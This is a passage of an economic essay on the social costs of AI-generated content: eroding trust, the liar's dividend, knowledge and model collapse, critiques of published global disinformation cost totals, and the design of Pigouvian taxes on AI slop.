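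Yet those readers used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days, though the effect faded and was too small to detect after the first week. After five months, 1.1 percentage points more of them were still subscribers, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can keep out some of the fakes. Readers then trust the newspaper a little less but need it more, because the alternatives have got worse faster.

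Campante and colleagues value the extra subscriptions at €456,000 a year. That is about what SZ would earn if all 285,000 of its online subscribers reacted the same way, since 1.1 per cent of them is roughly 3,100 people paying €145 each. This is revenue for the newspaper rather than a benefit to society, and part of it is money those readers would otherwise have spent elsewhere. Readers' stated willingness to pay for news did not change.

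The experiment tested a warning about fakes rather than the fakes themselves, and its participants already trusted the newspaper almost completely. A little-known local news site might well lose readers from the same quiz. The additional visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. A follow-up in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no lasting effect on concern or trust.

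### When doubt is a mistake

Lower trust isn't always harmful. If half the flood photographs are fake and checking is expensive, the driver is right to ignore them, because trusting them would cost her another 50 cents a photograph. Her $1 loss is caused by the fakes rather than by her doubt. But if only 10 per cent are fake and an alarming news report has convinced her that most are, she ignores them all and loses $1.80 on each instead of 30 cents, so the report has cost her $1.50 a photograph. Mistaken suspicion can have benefits, as it did for Amazon shoppers when it pushed prices down, but the driver gets none. Both of her cases would look the same in a survey that records falling trust.

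In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether warnings make people more accurate or only more suspicious. Of 897 Canadian adults, some watched a two-minute video on how to make a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes, some watched a video about making AI art, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, half genuine and half AI-made. The video about fake news raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16 per cent, or about four percentage points, for genuine items as much as for fakes. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

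To measure accuracy separately from suspicion, Tulin and colleagues used an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine items called fake)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of zero means pure guessing. The average d′ was 0.15, which is what someone would score by calling 53 per cent of the fakes and 47 per cent of the genuine items fake. The videos did not improve the average.

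Half of the items in the experiment were fake, but most news that people see is accurate. If 20 of every 1,000 stories are false, and people become four percentage points more likely to reject any story, they will reject about one more false story and 39 more true ones. The added suspicion does more good than harm only if believing a false story is more than about 49 times as harmful as dismissing a true one.

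People can also suspect real photographs as readily as AI-made ones. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a close AI copy. With no label, 47 per cent thought the real photograph was AI-made and 46 per cent thought the copy was. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. That belief may not have caused the difference, since the study randomised the pictures, not the beliefs, and asked about AI only after the sign-up decision. Some readers who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake. Average sign-ups barely differed between the randomised groups.

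### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to deny something real. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend*.

*The Liar's Dividend* tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw real political scandals followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely blaming misinformation raised support for the politician among both supporters and opponents, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and a fact-check could erase the gain. The false claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so the damage in these experiments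 was to accountability in a particular scandal rather than to shared trust, though people saw the claims only once or twice. The study dates from 2024, and such claims may work better against video as viewers get used to convincing fakes.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself as AI-made, but investigators found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked comments on his denial and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted the denial and 1.9 per cent believed it. Many commenters argued that no AI of the time could have produced the recording's overlapping voices and local jargon. In March 2024, 9.4 per cent of 106 comments trusted a recording of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan that was AI-made. Few of the doubters mentioned AI, and most judged the recording by who had posted it or which side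 they supported. Popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that Ardol's reputation mattered more than the technology.

A defendant can benefit from claiming that evidence is fake even if nobody believes him. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander at the International Criminal Court who could respond to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by claiming that somebody had cloned his voice. The judges may still have to deal with that claim before relying on the video.

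### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

AI could reduce shared knowledge even without producing fakes. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand bonds and shares as well as her own plans. People who work out a problem themselves usually gain both kinds of knowledge, and a little of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug for her own benefit and posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where it mostly helps strangers.

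An AI agent that gives her the fix removes her reason to work it out, so nobody writes the post. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify the mechanism to one line:

general knowledge next year = (1 − δ) × general knowledge now + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year and λ is how much knowledge a unit of effort adds. Knowledge settles where gains equal losses, at λ × effort ÷ δ. With δ at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, an effort of 0.4 keeps knowledge at 0.8. If AI halves the effort, knowledge drifts down to 0.4. It may fall further, because people who understand less gain less from their own effort and so make less of it. Below a tipping point, effort and knowledge keep reducing each other until both reach zero, and personalised advice becomes useless because nobody understands enough to apply it.

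Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome *knowledge collapse*. It can happen only if AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by cutting their effort sharply. Where a profession requires training, knowledge erodes but survives. In their model, welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, so the best AI would be deliberately imperfect. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore analyse policies that make its advice less precise. Kallel and El Louadi think such a policy is politically impossible and prefer helping people pool what they learn, which also raises welfare in the original model.

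Kallel and El Louadi's most serious objection is that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort. They also dispute the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that assumption looks weaker as AI systems make more discoveries of their own. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI-generated knowledge. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still erode unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning.

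The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Acemoglu and colleagues, reports a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. The paper identifies those subjects by having GPT-3.5 write its own version of each article and scoring how similar it is to the real one.

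These declines fit the theory, but programmers may have moved their questions to private chats without thinking any less. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish those answers instead. Losing a public question about a common error does little harm if every chatbot can already answer it. The harm would come with new software, when no model has learned the answer and nobody has posted it.

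Andrew Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean the "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people, as quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). Language models favour the most common ideas in their training data, and people who rely on them write more about those ideas, which then make up more of the next model's training data. If each round dropped the most unusual 5 per cent of views from a bell curve, and the next round's views formed a new, narrower bell curve, the spread would shrink by about 13 per cent a round and halve in five rounds. This assumes that nobody adds an unusual idea between rounds.

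*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses simulations of Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Copying is easier than learning, so it spreads, but copied knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and the population ends up no better off on average than if everyone had learned alone. Adding an AI to copy from does not remove the paradox. The population does better when people notice that a copied answer has failed and relearn the subject themselves.

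### Models trained on models

AI-made text can also damage later AI models, because developers train them on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5 per cent among the least-linked sites, such as those of hair salons and dog-walkers, and 11.6 per cent among the most-linked sites.

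*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Nature*, warns that repeatedly training each new model on the previous one's output makes models degenerate, which it calls *model collapse*. Rare examples disappear first, because each model sees only a sample of the previous model's output, and that sample may not include them.

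*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on model collapse and finds eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. In one image experiment, errors doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the model had got worse, while another said the model had not collapsed because it had stopped getting worse. Many alarming results also assume that developers delete all the real data after each round and train only on the last model's output. In practice developers keep the old data and add to it, which Schaeffer and colleagues argue avoids the most dramatic failures.

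*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that mixing in real data does not solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model improving as its training data grows. The two positions are compatible, because a model can stop gaining from more data without getting worse from one generation to the next. But synthetic content passed 0.1 per cent of the web long ago and new models have kept improving, so either developers filter the data well or the proof's assumptions don't hold in practice.

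Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare data seriously. It would hurt people whose language or circumstances seldom appear online, and they would probably not know what a model had lost. AI companies pay for filtering and have good reason to do it, so this part of the damage is closer to a private cost than the loss of public trust is. A developer that avoids AI text by favouring well-linked sites would also exclude much of what the hair salons and dog-walkers wrote themselves.

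### An index of information pollution

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, try to combine these harms in one model. They assume that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of low-quality content more. Producers ignore the harm that low-quality content does to others, and a platform that earns money from engagement may promote it. Readers check too little because most of the benefit goes to other people. When producers, platforms and readers all do what is best for themselves, the result is a *polluted information equilibrium*, in which cheaper AI makes society worse off. This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI can only assist people in high-quality work.

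Zhang and Zhang propose an Information Pollution Index to track the damage. It is a weighted sum of four inputs:

| Input | Proposed measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution density | Low-quality content's share of everything users see | Platforms' viewing records and a judgement of each item's quality |
| Welfare loss | Complaints per view, weighted by severity | Complaint records and a severity score for each type of harm |
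| Decay of trust | Extra users who leave after heavy exposure, relative to normal departures | Comparable groups with different exposure |
| Technology risk | How much less accurate detectors are on new AI models than on older data | Regular tests of detectors |

Each input's weight is the damage that a small rise in it would do to welfare, as a share of the damage from all four:

weight of input j = |∂W/∂Iⱼ| ÷ Σ |∂W/∂Iₖ|

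where W is total welfare and I is the level of an input. If small rises in the four inputs would cost society $6 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million, the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. But anyone who knew those dollar figures would already have the marginal external cost and would hardly need an index. Zhang and Zhang suggest setting the weights by a mixture of theory, estimates and expert judgement, so the experts' opinions about the harm would help decide how harmful the index makes it look. One of the four inputs is itself a welfare loss, which also risks counting the same harm twice.

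The SZ experiment is a problem for the trust measure. Readers who took the AI quiz trusted the news less, but about a third fewer of them cancelled. If the quiz counted as exposure, the formula would give about −0.3, so falling trust would count as an improvement. People may also lose trust in a platform but stay because it has no good rival.

The index has so far worked only in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, where it had a correlation of −0.84 with welfare. Zhang and Zhang built the index and the simulated economy from the same theory, so some agreement was likely. Even so, the combination of policies that produced the highest welfare did not produce the lowest index. Making content easier for consumers to check raised welfare from 78.05 to 79.29 but cut trust from 0.312 to 0.236, so people can be better off trusting less. Zhang and Zhang's recommended remedies include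 a tax on low-quality content, with a rate that would rise and fall with the index.

### Whether any of it can carry a price

The easiest part of this damage to price is the work of checking whether evidence is real, because people are paid to do it. If a defendant claims that a genuine video is AI-made and an expert needs 20 hours at $200 an hour to show otherwise, the claim costs $4,000, not counting the judge's time. Courts could count such claims, and newspapers could record what they spend verifying pictures. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, since people faked evidence long before it existed.

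Mistaken doubt is harder to price, but an experiment could do it. Researchers could show half the participants a warning about AI, then pay everyone according to how well they act on a mixture of genuine and fake flood alerts. The difference in earnings between the two groups would be the cost or benefit of the warning. To represent everyday life, the alerts would need a realistic share of fakes, but nobody knows that share, and it varies from one site to another.

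No comparable method exists yet for lost knowledge. In Kallel and El Louadi's version of the model, welfare is

W = gain from better advice − D × fall in general knowledge

and D, the value to society of a unit of general knowledge, has no agreed estimate or even a unit. The loss would also build up over decades, so the discount rate would matter about as much as it does for carbon. With D unknown, a total for damage to trust and knowledge could be almost any size. It could also have either sign, since moderately accurate AI leaves people better off in the model and nobody has located the point at which that stops being true.

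## Checking the global totals

Two companies have nonetheless published global totals. The larger comes from Sopra Steria (2026), a French technology and consulting group, which estimated in March that disinformation cost $417 billion in 2024. In a second edition, published on 1 December, it estimated the 2025 cost at $688 billion.

### How Sopra Steria reached its total

Sopra Steria combined existing studies, documented cases and economic modelling, an approach it says the IPCC inspired. Sopra Steria's *The global economic impact of disinformation* divides the 2024 total into three parts:

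- $393.1 billion of financial losses, from causes such as fraud, fake reviews, stock market manipulation and boycotts that rest on false claims
- $9.8 billion of social harm, such as missed vaccinations and poor mental health
- $14.2 billion of political costs, such as rerunning elections

The $417 billion is a middle scenario between a low one of $355.6 billion and a high one of $516.4 billion.

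According to BriefGlance's *Disinformation's Staggering $417 Billion Toll on the Global Economy* (2026), a second-hand summary, the modellers used the *Shapley value* to avoid counting losses twice. It divides a joint effect among its causes. With two causes, A and B,

share of A = ½ × (effect of A alone) + ½ × (effect of both − effect of B alone)

Suppose a false rumour alone would cut a company's market value by $2 billion, bad results alone would cut it by $4 billion, and the two together cut it by $10 billion. The rumour's share is the average of the $2 billion it would cut alone and the $6 billion it adds to the effect of the bad results, which is $4 billion. The bad results get the other $6 billion. The shares add up to the total, so nothing is counted twice. But this method needs the effect of each cause alone, which nobody can observe when both happened at once. It also doesn't separate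 losses to society from transfers between people.

The table sets the two editions side by side, in billions of dollars. The 2024 figures for share values and counterfeits come from BriefGlance.

| Part | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases influenced by fake reviews | 227 | 296 |
| Counterfeit goods | 28 | 260 |
| Lost stock market value | 60 | 70.6 |
| Deepfakes (for 2024, with other AI-enabled fraud) | 11 | 2.5 |
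| Everything else | 91 | 59 |
| Total | 417 | 688 |

*La désinformation n'a jamais coûté aussi cher* (Bernard, 2026) attributes part of the increase to the second edition's wider coverage and most of it to AI. The breakdown doesn't support this. Counterfeits account for $232 billion of the $271 billion increase, and they can't have grown ninefold in a year. The second edition probably counts more kinds of counterfeit, or counts sales where the first counted harm. The new total is also a third higher than the top of the 2024 range, so the choice of what to include affects the total more than the uncertainty the range covers.

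Sopra Steria's wording for the 2024 figures also varies. In its press release, it says the disinformation "industry" was worth $417 billion and calls the $393 billion "financial flows", but on its summary page it calls the same $393 billion "financial losses". Industry revenue, financial flows and losses are different things, and only losses are a social cost.

### The older $78 billion

The second company, the cybersecurity firm CHEQ, commissioned *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* from the economist Roberto Cavazos of the University of Baltimore. The report (Cavazos, 2019) puts the worldwide cost of fake news at $78 billion a year and gives enough detail to retrace most of the calculation.

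| Part | $ billion | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | 39 | 0.05 per cent of the $78 trillion value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation | 17 | The cost of misleading advice to American retirement savers |
| Reputation management | 9.54 | A forecast of the entire market for social media management and analytics in 2022 |
| Health | 9 | The yearly cost of vaccine-preventable disease among American adults |
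| Platform safety | 3 | Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook spends more on safety than Twitter's whole revenue |
| Election spending | 0.4 | 2 per cent of campaign spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | 0.25 | Advertising revenue of extremist and disinformation sites |

The United States accounts for a third of this worldwide total. The 2 per cent for elections comes from a study which found that false stories made up 2.6 per cent of hard news articles late in the 2016 American campaign. Cavazos rounded that down and applied it to money rather than articles.

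The largest part of Cavazos's total, $39 billion a year in stock market losses, is also the weakest. His main example is a mistaken ABC News report of December 2017 about Donald Trump and Russia, after which the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost $341 billion in 28 minutes. That is almost nine times his annual figure for the whole world. By the time ABC corrected the story, the loss had shrunk to $51 billion, but even that is more than $39 billion, so the annual figure can't be a sum of such falls. Cavazos describes the 0.05 per cent as a potential loss of "up to" that size, then treats it as the actual loss every year.

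The World Economic Forum (2025) was still citing the $78 billion figure in July 2025. Cavazos had opened his report with the Forum's ranking of misinformation among the top global risks, so each now adds to the other's credibility.

Both companies sell services to counter the problem whose cost they estimated. Sopra Steria sells SENSEE, a platform that watches social networks and news media for coordinated disinformation. The video on the *SENSEE* page quotes the $417 billion, and the page invites visitors to book a demonstration. The second edition's press release also promotes SENSEE, and compares the $688 billion with the $13.3 billion that companies spend on defence, a ratio of about fifty to one. Whether companies spend too little depends on how much harm another dollar of defence would prevent, which a total can't show.

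Sopra Steria's commercial interest doesn't make its figure wrong, and the company appointed a scientific committee. One of the committee's three members is Tiziana Assenza, the economist whose experiment offered people "misinformation insurance". Another works for Opsci.ai, which VOVWORLD's *Fake news costs global economy 417 billion USD annually* names as a partner in the study.

### Four questions

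Four questions help to show how much of such a total is a social cost:

1. Is it a loss or a transfer?
2. Did false information cause it, or only influence it?
3. Compared with what?
4. How much of it is due to AI?

The $227 billion for fake reviews, more than half of the 2024 total, does poorly on the first three. Sopra Steria describes it as consumer spending that fake reviews influenced, but BriefGlance lists it under "losses". A shopper who spends $40 on a kettle after reading a fake review still has the kettle and might have bought it anyway, so by the informed-choice benchmark she has usually lost much less than $40.

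Fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar in the imitation shop and up to 1 per cent of the price on Amazon. At those rates, the loss on the $227 billion would be about $27 billion or up to $2.3 billion. Neither rate can be reliably applied to the whole sum. The imitation shop always put the fake reviews on the worst of five products, and the Amazon study covers only markets where some seller had bought reviews. Reviews also steer people to hotels and restaurants, which neither study covered.

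Both rates are averages over all shoppers, including those the fakes didn't sway. If the $227 billion covers only purchases that fakes redirected, the right rate is the loss per redirected purchase, which was about a sixth of the price in the Amazon study and roughly the whole price in the imitation shop.

| What the $227 billion covers | Loss at Amazon rates | Loss at imitation-shop rates |
|---|---|---|
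| All purchases in markets with fake reviews | $2.3 billion | $27 billion |
| Only purchases that fakes redirected | $38 billion | close to $227 billion |

In the second edition, Sopra Steria says that fake reviews "redirect" purchases, which favours the bottom row. Few real products are as bad as the one in the imitation shop, so $38 billion is the more believable figure in that row. That figure is still too high if some of those buyers would have chosen the same product without the fake reviews.

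### Shares, counterfeits and scams

Most lost stock market value is a transfer between investors when the price recovers. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136 billion in value, according to a Reuters figure cited by the World Economic Forum. An investor who panicked and sold a $100 share for $99 lost a dollar, and the buyer gained one once the price recovered. Investors who did nothing ended up where they started. False reports do have a real cost if they make investors so wary that companies have to pay more to raise money, but the fall in share prices doesn't measure that cost.

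Some falls in share price are lasting because a false story has driven customers away. The share price then reflects the profits investors expect the company to lose, so adding the lost profits to the lost market value would count the same harm twice. The customers' money has also gone elsewhere, often to a rival.

Counterfeits cause losses, though these are usually smaller than the sales figure. In an invented example, a man pays $100 for trainers he believes are genuine. The real pair costs $50 to make and is worth $100 to him, while the fake costs $15 to make and is worth $40. He loses $60, the genuine maker loses $50 of profit and the counterfeiter gains $85, so society loses $25 on a $100 sale. The loss can also exceed the price, as when a fake heart drug that costs $20 kills the person who takes it.

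The $11 billion for deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud and the $5.5 billion for crypto scams are mostly stolen money, which is a transfer. VOVWORLD also counts as a loss the roughly $16 billion that social media platforms earn from fraudulent content. Sopra Steria gives a similar figure, $16.4 billion, for Meta's advertising revenue from such content, to illustrate how much money there is in deception. Scammers pay for advertisements out of what they steal, so adding this revenue to the thefts counts the same money twice. If a scammer takes $1,000 from a victim and spends $300 of it on ads, the total loss is still $1,000.

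### Health and politics

The health figures include both overestimates and underestimates. Cavazos attributes the whole $9 billion cost of vaccine-preventable disease among American adults to misinformation, though many people miss a vaccine for other reasons. Applying the 5 to 30 per cent share that the Johns Hopkins researchers assumed for COVID-19 would reduce Cavazos's figure to between $0.45 billion and $2.7 billion.

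Sopra Steria's $9.8 billion for social harm looks far too low by contrast. At the American value of $13.7 million for each death prevented, it would cover about 715 deaths worldwide, leaving nothing for hospital care or mental illness. Economists use lower values in poorer countries, which would raise that number, but the estimate can hardly include deaths at close to full value. Even a tenth of the American deaths that Higgins and colleagues attributed to misinformation in 2021 would come to $62 billion at the American value.

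The political costs are more straightforward. A government that has to rerun an election or pay analysts to track foreign propaganda uses staff time and money that could have gone to something else. An estimate should count only costs beyond what the government would have spent anyway, since states watched for foreign propaganda long before social media. Public spending figures don't include the effects of electing a worse government.

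### AI's share

Deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud make up 2.6 per cent of the 2024 total, and deepfakes alone make up 0.4 per cent of the 2025 one. Sopra Steria also estimates that AI has increased the economic impact of disinformation by 15 to 20 per cent. If the $417 billion already includes that increase, AI added

417 − 417 ÷ 1.15 = $54 billion, up to 417 − 417 ÷ 1.20 = $70 billion

Even if AI caused all of the $11 billion of fraud, another $43 billion to $59 billion would have to come from other parts of the total. Fake reviews are an unlikely source, because AI makes them hardly any cheaper or more effective. Without them, AI would have to account for a quarter to a third of the remaining costs, including those of stock market rumours, counterfeits and political harm. That is a large share for a technology that had been in wide use for two years.

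The second edition relies on two other signs of AI's influence. Sopra Steria cites a count of 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, which according to Bernard is 16 times the number in 2023. But the number of fakes is a poor guide to the harm they do. Sopra Steria also cites a finding by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that an AI-assisted fraud brings in 4.5 times as much as an ordinary one. That may be because larger and better-organised gangs are more likely to use AI.

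### What is missing

The published parts of both totals leave out the time people lose to junk. If a billion people each lost one minute a day, and an hour of their free time were worth $9, the cost would be about $55 billion a year. Nobody has measured the minutes, but by this guess, lost time could easily cost more than the plausible loss from fake reviews.

VOVWORLD reports that, according to the study, misinformation reduces consumers' trust and therefore their spending. Consumers keep the money they don't spend, so the loss is smaller than the drop in spending. It consists of the consumer surplus on what they would have bought and the sellers' lost profit. The published parts of the total also put no price on victims' distress, genuine evidence that people wrongly doubt, or knowledge that people don't share. Correcting for transfers and for purchases that would have happened anyway would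 remove most of the $417 billion. But deaths at full value and lost time could add more than $100 billion on their own, so the true cost could be well below the published total or above it.

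## Taxing the source of the harm

Even a correct global total would not tell a government what to charge a content farm. A Pigouvian tax depends on the harm that one more page, message or post does:

tax per unit = marginal external cost, at the quantity that is best for society

The tax on one more useless washing-machine article would be $5, equal to the harm it does. A farm that expects to make $4 from the article before tax will not publish it, while one that expects to make $9 will, for a net gain to society of $4. The government doesn't need to know what either farm earns, which is one reason economists often prefer such a tax to a ban.

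The case for taxing AI-made junk in this way rests on four premises:

1. The content harms people other than those who make or request it.
2. The harm follows something that a tax office can count.
3. The government can set the rate close to the harm.
4. The tax destroys less value than it saves.

### Crowded attention

Unwanted messages are the clearest case of harm to third parties, because each one takes attention away from the recipient and from every other sender. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, model one recipient and many senders. Each sender has one message and would earn a different profit if she read it. She can't tell the messages apart from the outside, so she opens some at random. Senders keep joining until the last one only breaks even:

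(messages read ÷ messages sent) × profit of the last sender = cost of sending a message

Suppose 100 firms could write to her, with profits spread evenly from $1 down to nothing, and she opens 20 letters. If a letter costs 5 cents to send, 80 firms write. The least profitable of these would earn 20 cents if she opened its letter and has a one-in-four chance of that, so it just breaks even. The 20 opened letters earn $12 and the 80 letters cost $4 to send, so the gain is $8. With a tax of 15 cents a letter, only the 50 most profitable firms write. The 20 opened letters then earn $15 and sending costs $2.50, so the gain, including the tax revenue, rises to $12.50.

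The recipient is no worse off, and if the profitable letters also interest her more, she gains and opens more of them. But if she already reads everything and would like to read more, Anderson and de Palma find that a small subsidy raises the total gain, because senders ignore what readers get from their messages. A tax that helps when inboxes are crowded could therefore do harm on a small mailing list whose members read everything.

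Their result also assumes that the messages most profitable to senders are at least as good for the recipient as the rest, and that she can stop reading at any time without further loss. Fraud breaks both assumptions. A scammer with a cloned voice may earn more from an answered call than an honest shop does, so a charge per call would drive out the shops first.

Some bad AI output does not meet the first premise. Employers bear the cost of workslop, and the woman a chatbot steered into an expensive loan bears her own loss. A tax could in principle correct her mistake, as cigarette taxes partly do for smokers, but the rate would have to match a loss she may never notice.

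### A page and a private chat

AI companies measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An op-ed in The American Prospect argues that a tax on tokens is feasible because the companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a rate of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*.

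In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that anyone can define a token. His doubt is reasonable because each developer decides how its models split text, so a tax per token would reward developers for making tokens longer. A tax on what customers pay for tokens would avoid that problem.

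The bigger difficulty is that harm doesn't follow tokens, however carefully the tax office counts them. Suppose a farm has a model write a 1,000-token page of useless advice. A thousand people open it and each loses 5 seconds. At $25 an hour, they lose

1,000 × 5 ÷ 3,600 × $25 = about $35

A man who uses 1,000 tokens to ask a chatbot how to apologise to his brother does no harm to third parties. The right tax is 3.5 cents a token on the page and zero on the chat. At Cuban's maximum rate, the tax on each would be 0.05 cents, about one 70,000th of the harm the page does. If a uniform rate were high enough to cover that harm, the man would pay $35 for his chat.

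A rate in between doesn't help much. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1973 that the best single rate for uses that do different amounts of harm is an average, weighted by how strongly each use responds to the tax:

best single rate = Σ (harm of each use × its response) ÷ Σ responses

If one 1,000-token output in 10,000 becomes a page like the farm's, the others stay private and all of them respond equally, the best single rate is 0.35 cents per output, or $3.50 per million tokens. This would raise about as much money as the pages cost their readers. But it would add only 0.35 cents to the cost of an article that the farm buys for 10 cents, so the farm would go on publishing. If the responses also follow a straight line, this tax achieves one ten-thousandth of the gain from a tax on the harmful pages alone. (The fraction always equals the harmful share of all outputs.)

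### What else a tax office could count

A page does its harm when people open it, so a better tax would apply to publishing or to the revenue that readers bring in. RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* proposes charging producers by the volume of their output, so officials wouldn't have to judge which output is good. It leaves open, as a political question, whether OpenAI should pay for everything its customers make. The choice also affects whether the tax works, because OpenAI can't tell which of its outputs a customer will publish.

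A platform can track uploads and charge for them because it receives them. RightsTech reports that the music service Deezer now gets about 75,000 AI-made tracks a day, which make up 44 per cent of uploads but less than 3 per cent of streams. A charge of $3 a track would cost a musician who releases a dozen songs a year $36, and would cost the people uploading those AI tracks a total of $225,000 a day. The charge should also apply to human-made tracks, since a bad song takes up the same space whether a person or an AI made it. On the open web, where nobody controls uploads, a charge per page would be much harder to collect. It would also fall on programmers who answer strangers' questions for free.

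A tax on advertising revenue is tied more closely to readers' attention. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (Kazemi and Mihalcea, 2023) describes the economist Paul Romer's proposal to tax revenue from targeted advertising, which he hopes would push platforms towards other business models. When critics objected that companies might switch models and leave nothing to tax, Romer replied that this would be an improvement. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

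These proposals target what platforms choose to promote and would do little to content farms directly. A tax on revenue would deter expensive work before it deterred slop, which costs very little to produce. Suppose the useless page carries five cheap ads and earns the farm about $2.40 from its thousand readers. Since the page cost 10 cents to write, the farm will publish it at any tax rate below about 96 per cent. A newspaper that spends $500 on a story and earns $550 will drop the story at a rate of 10 per cent.

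In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, the critic Mike Pepi proposes an annual tax on AI companies worth more than roughly $1 billion, set at about 1 per cent of their market value.

The table shows the amount due under each tax for three pieces of text, assuming that ads beside the newspaper story sell for $6.55 per thousand and ads beside the useless page for a tenth of that.

| Tax | Useless AI page, 1,000 readers (harm: $35) | Newspaper story by a human, 1,000 readers | Private chat |
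|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per million tokens | 0.05 cents | nothing | 0.05 cents |
| $3 per item published | $3 | $3 | nothing |
| 10% of advertising revenue | 33 cents | $3.28 | nothing |
| 1% of AI companies' value | nothing extra | nothing | nothing |

Only the charge per item would make the useless page unprofitable, but it would also stop a retired plumber from posting good advice for free. Under the advertising tax, the newspaper would pay ten times as much as the content farm.

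### Setting the rate

A rate doesn't have to be exact to do some good. If every page does the same harm and publishers respond to the tax in a straight line, then

loss from a wrong rate = ½ × (tax − harm)² × pages deterred per dollar of tax

Suppose each page costs other people $3 and each dollar of tax deters 1,000 pages. Without a tax, the loss is $4,500. A $2 tax cuts it to $500, but a $7 tax raises it to $8,000. Under these assumptions, any tax below twice the harm is better than none, and any higher tax is worse. A government unsure of the harm should therefore err on the low side. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon survey, also suggests that governments can deliberately set the rate below the harm to limit the distortion.

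The harm from false information is much harder to measure than wasted time, which an economist can at least estimate in seconds. Faivre and Cen list false information among AI's externalities because it is cheap to produce, while users, platforms and public institutions pay to check and correct it. But they find the harms too diffuse to attribute easily to particular outputs, platforms or decisions. A mother might skip a vaccine after seeing a dozen rumours online, reading a chatbot's vague answer and talking to a friend. All of these may have contributed, and a tax office has no way to work out each one's share of the harm.

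Kazemi and Mihalcea borrow an approach from climate policy that doesn't require estimating the damage. A government would choose a target for reducing misinformation and set the tax high enough to meet it. Platforms would pay the tax only on false posts that had gone viral, since a rumour that few people see is less likely to do real damage. The government would still have to decide which posts are false, and Kazemi and Mihalcea leave the definition of misinformation to readers, on a "know it when we see it" basis.

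In practice, the tax would probably rely on fact-checkers' flags. In the Facebook study of vaccine posts, unflagged posts had 46 times the effect of flagged ones, so such a tax would miss most of the damage. Kazemi and Mihalcea also justify the tax partly with an estimate that fake news costs the world $78 billion, but that estimate is too weak to support a tax of any size.

### What a tax would destroy

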